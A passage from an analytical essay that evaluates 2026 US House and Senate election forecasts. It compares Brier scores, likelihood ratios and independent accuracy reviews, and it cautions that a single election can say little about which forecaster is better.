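Among the 2026 forecasts, The Economist's Senate forecast comes closest to its expected movement, although it hardly changed before the count. A forecast that stays at 50% until the count always has movement of 0.25, which is exactly the expected figure, so passing this test doesn't show that a forecaster used the campaign's news well. The six low or fairly ordinary figures from 2026 can't be pooled to make a stronger case either, because they all describe one election in which the polls drifted towards the party that won. Ebanks and colleagues likewise say that readers can prove their model wrong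 only by looking at many events together.

### Who won the forecasting contest

Two days after the election, Morris published scores for FiftyPlusOne and its rivals. These are the Brier scores for the final forecasts of control.

| Forecaster | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 0.0003 | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.0016 | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 0.003 | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 0.004 | 0.060 |
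| The Economist | 0.005 | about 0.23 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 0.026 | about 0.13 |

FiftyPlusOne graded itself on six measures that it chose. It ranked itself second overall, behind Silver Bulletin, which at least suggests that it didn't choose the measures just to come first. It also acknowledges that very small differences in method could have put any of several forecasters at the top of the House table. But it wrongly says that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score zero. With one result per chamber, these scores measure little except how high each forecaster's probability was.

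The comparisons over time need more caution. Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats an average 89% chance of winning the House from late May to election day, compared with 87% on Polymarket and 84% on Kalshi. But FiftyPlusOne didn't launch its forecast until 3 August, so its figures for the first two months or so can't have been published at the time, whereas the market prices were live.

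According to the post, FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi for both chambers on each of the 95 days from 1 August. Like the daily scores for 2024, those 95 wins all depend on a single result in each chamber.

The Democrats' Senate win favours Silver Bulletin's 82% forecast over a 50% forecast by 0.82 ÷ 0.50, or 1.64 to 1. A reader who thought the two forecasters equally good before the election should now give Silver Bulletin a 62% chance of being the better one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about six such results in a row. A Democratic loss would have been more informative, favouring the 50% forecast by 0.50 ÷ 0.18, or 2.8 to 1. In the House, where all the final forecasts were high, the result favours FiftyPlusOne's 98% over Decision Desk HQ's 84% by only 1.17 to 1.

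A forecaster who thought the Senate was even would have been more surprised by 56 seats than one who expected 53, so the size of the victory favours Silver Bulletin by more than 1.64 to 1. It also counts against every forecaster in the table, because all of them expected a much closer election.

FiftyPlusOne has better support from an independent comparison by The New York Times, which covered hundreds of races. It found that FiftyPlusOne's forecasts of individual races were the most accurate over the whole campaign, although prediction markets did better in the final days (Morris, 2026, *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*). But the races shared one national error. Democrats won every House seat that Cook rated a toss-up, and in such a year a forecaster that leaned slightly further towards them than its rivals would score better almost everywhere.

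Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) shows how much one state can affect a comparison of forecasts. Good Judgment, a company that employs people with strong forecasting records, scored its own forecasters at 0.086 and Polymarket at 0.101 over 16 Senate races. In Iowa, its forecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won narrowly, and that race accounts for about two-fifths of the difference between the two scores. If he had lost, the gap would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.
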